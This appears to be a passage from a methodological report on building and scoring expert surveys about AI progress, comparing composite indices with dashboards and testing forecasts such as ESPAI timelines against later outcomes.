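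### Testing the result

The organisers can find out how fragile an index is by building it in several ways. For the first round of the invented survey, the results are:

| Change to the index | Result |
|---|---|
| None (equal weights, risk counted as bad) | +23.3 |
| Geometric mean, adding 200 | +17.6 |
| Leave out safety investment | +20 |
| Leave out risk | +55 |
| Leave out capabilities | -5 |
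| Weight risk at 60% and the others at 20% each | -2 |
| Count capabilities as bad | -30 |

If 400 different people answered each question, sampling error would be only about ±4 points. Publishing the result as "+23.3 ± 4" would report that error correctly but leave out the other sources of uncertainty, which are all more important.

The OECD handbook also describes testing weights at random. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1 for each weight, divides each number by their total so that the weights add up to one, and repeats this 10,000 times. About 11% of these weightings would make the example's index negative if risk counts as bad, and about 95% would if capabilities count as bad too. Whether the outlook appears good or bad therefore depends much more on the sign given to capabilities than on the weights. Organisers who can't agree on that sign should publish both versions or neither.

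### Two AI indices that are not surveys

Two well-known composites already carry names that suggest a measure of what experts expect from AI. Neither is one.

The business school IMD runs an AI Safety Clock, modelled on the Doomsday Clock for nuclear war. Midnight stands for the point at which AI outside human control could do significant harm. According to IMD (2024), a team of its own experts set the clock at 29 minutes to midnight when the clock launched. A year later it stood at 20 minutes, after what IMD (2025) called the largest single adjustment so far. IMD (2026) moved it to 18 minutes in March.

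IMD's *AI Safety Clock* says that its team follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, does its own research and takes in published expert opinion. The team considers how sophisticated and autonomous AI systems are and how far they can affect the physical world, along with regulation and company policies. The description mentions no questionnaire and gives no weights. An expert's published estimate may influence the team, but nobody asks a defined group of experts the same question each time, so the clock has no sample, response rate or balance.

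The clock's signs resemble those in the version of the invented index that gave -30, since more capable AI moves the clock closer to midnight and effective regulation can move it back. The clock can also hide developments that offset each other. In the six months before the March 2026 move, the European Union began enforcing its AI law while the American government pressed AI companies to remove safeguards. The published result was a two-minute move, so readers can't tell how many minutes each development added or took away.

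The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) discloses much more about how it is constructed. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collects evidence on 37 indicators for nine AI companies. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms, though not every expert grades every area. The institute averages the grades within each area, then averages the six results with equal weight.

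This index uses a questionnaire sent to the companies about their practices, such as who tests a system before its release. Five of the nine companies responded. The graders assess what companies are doing and have committed to do, and the grade includes no forecast of whether safety practices will get better or worse.

The published grades also show how averaging lets high grades offset low ones. Anthropic has the highest overall grade, a C+, which averages grades including a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for "existential safety", its preparation for extreme risks from future AI. The institute publishes the grade for each area, so readers who consider extreme risks the main issue can see the D+. If the overall grade were capped at the lowest area grade, Anthropic would get a D+ overall.

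Comparisons between editions need care because the indicators and graders can change. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but the institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one grader. The drop could reflect OpenAI's conduct, the new indicators, the new grader or some mixture.

### One figure or several

The best argument for a composite is that people will use it. A single number fits in a headline or on a chart, and it lets officials quickly see whether anything has changed. The OECD handbook reports that supporters of composites argue a summary figure attracts the media and, through them, policymakers. Averaging also reduces noise. In the invented survey, each balance has a sampling error of about 5 to 8 points, compared with 4 for the index.

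Composite indices can work well in business surveys. Wohlrabe found a correlation of 0.77 between the ifo index and annual growth in German GDP in the same quarter, and the index moves financial markets within moments of its release. But its two questions concern the same firm's business, and "better" means the same thing in both. If firms are doing well now but expect a decline, the average fairly summarizes a mixed picture. Questions about AI capabilities, risk and safety investment don't share a subject in this way.

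The alternative is a dashboard, which shows the separate balances side by side. This approach proved useful in the pandemic. *Supply chain disruptions and the effects on the global economy* (Attinasi, Balatti et al., 2022) used the PMI's output and delivery-time series separately to identify supply-chain shocks. Slower deliveries alongside rising output suggest strong demand, while slower deliveries alongside falling output suggest disruption. The headline PMI combines the two series, which obscures this distinction.

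A dashboard of AI balances could be just as informative. If the balances for risk and safety investment both rise, experts may expect a response to the danger, but if only the risk balance rises, they may expect none. The organisers can also count how many of the experts who expect more risk also expect more spending, which separate balances don't show.

For AI surveys, a dashboard of three figures is the better main result. It takes up one more line than a composite, but nobody has to decide whether capable AI is good. A composite makes more sense within a subject, where several questions about risk can share a sign and averaging them reduces noise. Organisers who want one figure for the overall outlook can ask for it directly: "Taking everything into account, will AI's effect on the world over the next five years be better than its effect today, about the same or worse?" Each expert would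 then apply their own signs and weights, so the organisers wouldn't have to choose them.

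## Checking directional answers against what happened

Once the period a directional question covers has ended, anyone can compare the experts' answers with the outcome, provided the surveyor fixed the scoring rules before asking. Suppose most experts say that safety spending will rise, and it grows by 8%. They were right if the no-change band is 5% and wrong if it is 10%, so a surveyor who picks the band afterwards can get either result. The surveyor also needs to fix the outcome measure in advance, including the date of the data, because publishers revise their figures. A complete rule might be "the number of full-time safety researchers that five named companies report by 1 March 2028, counting any change within 5% as no change".

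The surveyor also has to decide how to combine the experts' answers into one group forecast. Using the most common answer is safer than using the sign of the net balance. If 30% say "rise", 60% "no change" and 10% "fall", the balance is +20, which would count as a forecast of a rise even though most experts expect no change.

### Comparing hits with luck

When nearly everything rises, a panel can have a high hit rate without any skill. Suppose it answers "rise" to 18 of 20 questions and "fall" to the other two, and 18 of the 20 quantities then rise. If the forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, the chance of a match on any one question would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, which gives 16.4 hits on average. A panel with 16 hits has therefore shown no skill, even though it was right 80% of the time, and answering "rise" to every question would have given 18 hits.

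With these totals, only three scores are possible:

| Falls the panel foresaw | Hits | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 80.5% |
| 1 | 18 | 18.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.5% |

The econometricians Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published a standard test of directional skill in 1992. It uses the hit rate H, the chance rate C and the number of questions n:

S = (H - C) / √(V₁ - V₂)

V₁ = C(1 - C) / n

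V₂ = [(2x - 1)²y(1 - y) + (2y - 1)²x(1 - x)] / n + 4xy(1 - x)(1 - y) / n²

Here x is the share of forecasts that predict a rise, and y is the share of quantities that rise. In a large sample, luck alone produces an S above 1.64 only about 5% of the time.

For the panel with 16 hits, S is -0.5. With 18 hits it would be 2.0, which looks like skill, but the table shows that 18 or more hits would happen by luck about one time in five. The formula is unreliable here because only two quantities fell, so the exact probabilities are better. If half the forecasts had been "rise" and half the quantities had risen, 16 hits would give an S of 2.8, and a score that high would happen by luck only about 1% of the time.

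If the panel says "rise" on every question, S becomes zero divided by zero, and no number of hits can demonstrate skill. This is another reason to ask about the speed of AI progress rather than the level. The test also treats each question as separate evidence. One strong new AI system could raise the scores on 20 benchmarks at once, so 20 hits in the same year may be little more evidence of skill than one hit.

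### Forecasts that keep moving the same way

Many AI forecasts concern events that may be decades away, so analysts can't score them yet, but they can examine how the forecasts change. Experts who expect to bring a date forward next year should do so now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that experts react too slowly to evidence.

The date of an event that hasn't happened should, if anything, drift later. Take an expert who thinks HLMI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, which makes it 50% likely within about 13.5 years. If a year passes without it, the expert still expects to wait 13.5 years, so the date moves a year later. ESPAI's even-odds dates for HLMI have moved the other way. Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three rounds, and Portfolio.hu those for 2024:

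| Round | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labour | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

Three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence on their own. If each revision were equally likely to be earlier or later, all three would go the same way one time in four. The first revision was also only one year. AI Impacts changed the 2022 result by the same amount, from 2059 to 2060, by improving its code and data cleaning. The forecast for full automation first shifted to a date 28 years later, before it started moving earlier.

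Forecasts for specific tasks are similarly mixed. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 later, a balance of +31. If the tasks moved independently and either direction was equally likely, at least 21 would move earlier about one time in 18. But compared with 2016, three of 18 task dates had moved earlier and 15 later, a balance of -67.

Part of that second balance may be an artefact. ESPAI keeps tasks on its list even if AI can arguably do them already, and respondents answer in years from the present. If a task seemed two years away in 2016 and one year away in 2023, its predicted date moves from 2018 to 2024, which counts as later.

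One piece of news can also affect many forecasts at once. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and even unbiased forecasters might have moved most of their dates earlier after such a surprise. The 21 dates that moved earlier may therefore reflect one event. An analyst would need many rounds with separate surprises to show that experts are consistently slow to react.

A change in who answered probably doesn't explain the 13-year shift in 2023, since respondents from the two original venues agreed with the rest. There is also a six-year gap between the first two rounds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the 2016 results with forecasts from 296 researchers who had presented at the same two conferences, but its questions were reworded, so it is a poor substitute for a round in that gap.

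The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the 2023 answers about HLMI and full automation with equal weight, then took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. This gave an even-odds date of 2073, between the published dates of 2047 and 2116. A change of method between rounds could therefore shift the date by more than the 13 years it moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts used the same basic method in both of those rounds but planned to use Adamczewski's code for later ones, so part of the five-year shift in 2024 could come from the analysis.

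Even if the method stays constant, the mean can move when only a minority of experts change their minds. Adamczewski found that experts' probabilities for full automation by 2080 or 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%. If a tenth of the experts moved from the low cluster to the high one, the mean would rise by almost 10 percentage points, but the median might hardly change.

This is reasonable evidence that researchers moved their predicted dates earlier after 2022, but the revisions alone are little evidence that they should have done so sooner. Judging that requires looking at what AI has done.

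### The record so far

The first check was moderately encouraging. Levermore (2023) examined the 2016 ESPAI forecasts for specific tasks and judged that the experts had expected nine milestones by the time of the check, while ten had happened. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Multiplying all the forecast waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

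As of early 2023, the experts' forecasts had not been clearly too slow or too fast. But their score was only slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone would have gotten by giving every event a 50% chance. Levermore also had to judge which milestones AI had reached, and changing his mind about two of them had moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

Forecasts about mathematics turned out much worse. According to Grace and colleagues, researchers in the 2023 ESPAI expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In LEAP's *Wave 2*, conducted in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81% and another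 quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

AI did it about a year later. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was used to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified that proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

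One miss doesn't prove that the LEAP experts were poor forecasters, since events with a 10% probability should happen about one time in ten. The ESPAI forecast is harder to excuse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median date in the 2024 round was about 2054. If that figure is comparable with the 2023 one, researchers made their forecast about four years later when the event was less than two years away.

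Whether a forecast has come true can depend on the question's exact conditions. In mid-2026, the 17 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median date of December 2035. That question requires AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so an event that resolves LEAP's question may not resolve this one.

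In October 2026, Todd, a LEAP panellist, scored 18 months of forecasts by different groups. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Most things those leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

These are some of the forecasts for the end of 2026 and what had happened by the time Todd wrote:

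| Quantity | Forecast for end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts were higher than most other panellists' forecasts, so those panellists missed by even more. Todd explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the earlier forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This would also explain why Levermore found no clear bias in 2023.

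Scoring forecasts before their deadline favours the conclusion that forecasters were too cautious, though. A forecast for December can prove too low by July, but it can't prove too high until December. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies may turn out to be too high. Early scoring can't explain a gap as large as 94% against 32%, but an analyst comparing groups should wait for every question to close. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, so they were not too cautious about everything.

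### Right direction, wrong speed

Every quantity in that table rose, so experts who expected a small rise would have answered every directional question correctly, just like those who expected the enormous rises that occurred. The superforecasters and the public, whom Todd ranks as the worst at judging speed, could have had perfect directional scores.

Asking whether progress will speed up is a stricter test, but it has the same limitation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's study of internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that, by October 2026, the company's AI systems were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even 1.3 times is outside a 10% no-change band, so "faster" is the correct answer across that range. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports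 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An answer of "faster" based on that expectation would also have been correct, although the actual speedup was probably several times larger than the 15–30% he expected.

METR's result may not hold for the whole field. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that the measure covers tasks that are easy to check. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was also partly catching up with its rivals.

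Expert forecasts of the speed of AI progress can quickly become outdated, as one from LEAP's eighth wave shows. The median expert expected AI's time horizon at 80% success to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, while superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3. On 8 May, before the wave closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was 84% of the rise the experts expected by December, with more than seven months to go. Naam reads METR's chart as showing about 4 hours for the same preview, which would exceed all three medians. This discrepancy is a good reason to name the exact data release in the survey question.

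Measurement noise is a bigger problem for questions about speed. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) says its test has relatively few tasks left that the newest systems can't do. An analyst needs three of these measurements to score whether the time horizon grew by a larger factor in 2027 than in 2026. If each could be several times too high or too low, the direction may be impossible to determine, so METR would need harder tasks before anyone could rely on that question.

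Whether an answer proves right also depends on the choice of tasks. Naam argues that AI does far worse on real work than on benchmarks, citing data from inside two AI companies. The tasks that AI completed with 80% success were about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's, because METR times people with general programming skills, and specialists may be up to ten times faster. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. An expert who answered "slower" could therefore be right about work at OpenAI even if the benchmark showed otherwise.

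### Scoring forecasts about risk and safety spending

Analysts can at least check capability forecasts against frequent outcomes. The Delphi study's forecasts concern catastrophes by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the definition of catastrophe covers mass deaths, huge financial losses, and civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Analysts can count deaths and financial losses, but they could reasonably disagree about whether damage to democracy has reached that scale.

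Even a clear outcome might be weak evidence of the forecasts' accuracy, because the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the 18 risks rated above 10% overlap. A few years without a catastrophe would count against the experts if the risks were independent, but could be what they expected if all 18 described the same event. Governments might also respond to the warnings by taking extra precautions, which would make it impossible to score the forecasts that assumed none.

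Directional answers about a probability are also hard to check, because the probability can't be observed. The surveyor has to ask instead about something that happens often enough to count, such as serious incidents per million users. This is only a partial substitute, since these incidents could become rarer while the chance of a disaster grows.

Safety spending is easier to observe in principle, but there is no equivalent of the official production figures that economists use to check business surveys. Companies can also relabel existing work as safety research. Counting staff under a fixed definition would make that harder to hide. For each subject, a surveyor could use a series like these:

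| Subject | Possible outcome series | What to fix before the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of capability progress | Points gained per year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | The version of the index, and whether unreleased systems count |
| Risk from current systems | Deaths in AI incidents per million users | The database, its rules for including incidents and the source for user numbers |
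| Safety investment | Safety researchers as a share of all research staff at named companies | The definition of safety research, and what happens if companies merge or stop reporting |

The surveyor should collect several past years of data for each series before the first round. These data provide the reference point and help the surveyor choose a sensible no-change band. They also show how often the quantity has risen, which the surveyor needs to know to distinguish forecasting skill from luck.
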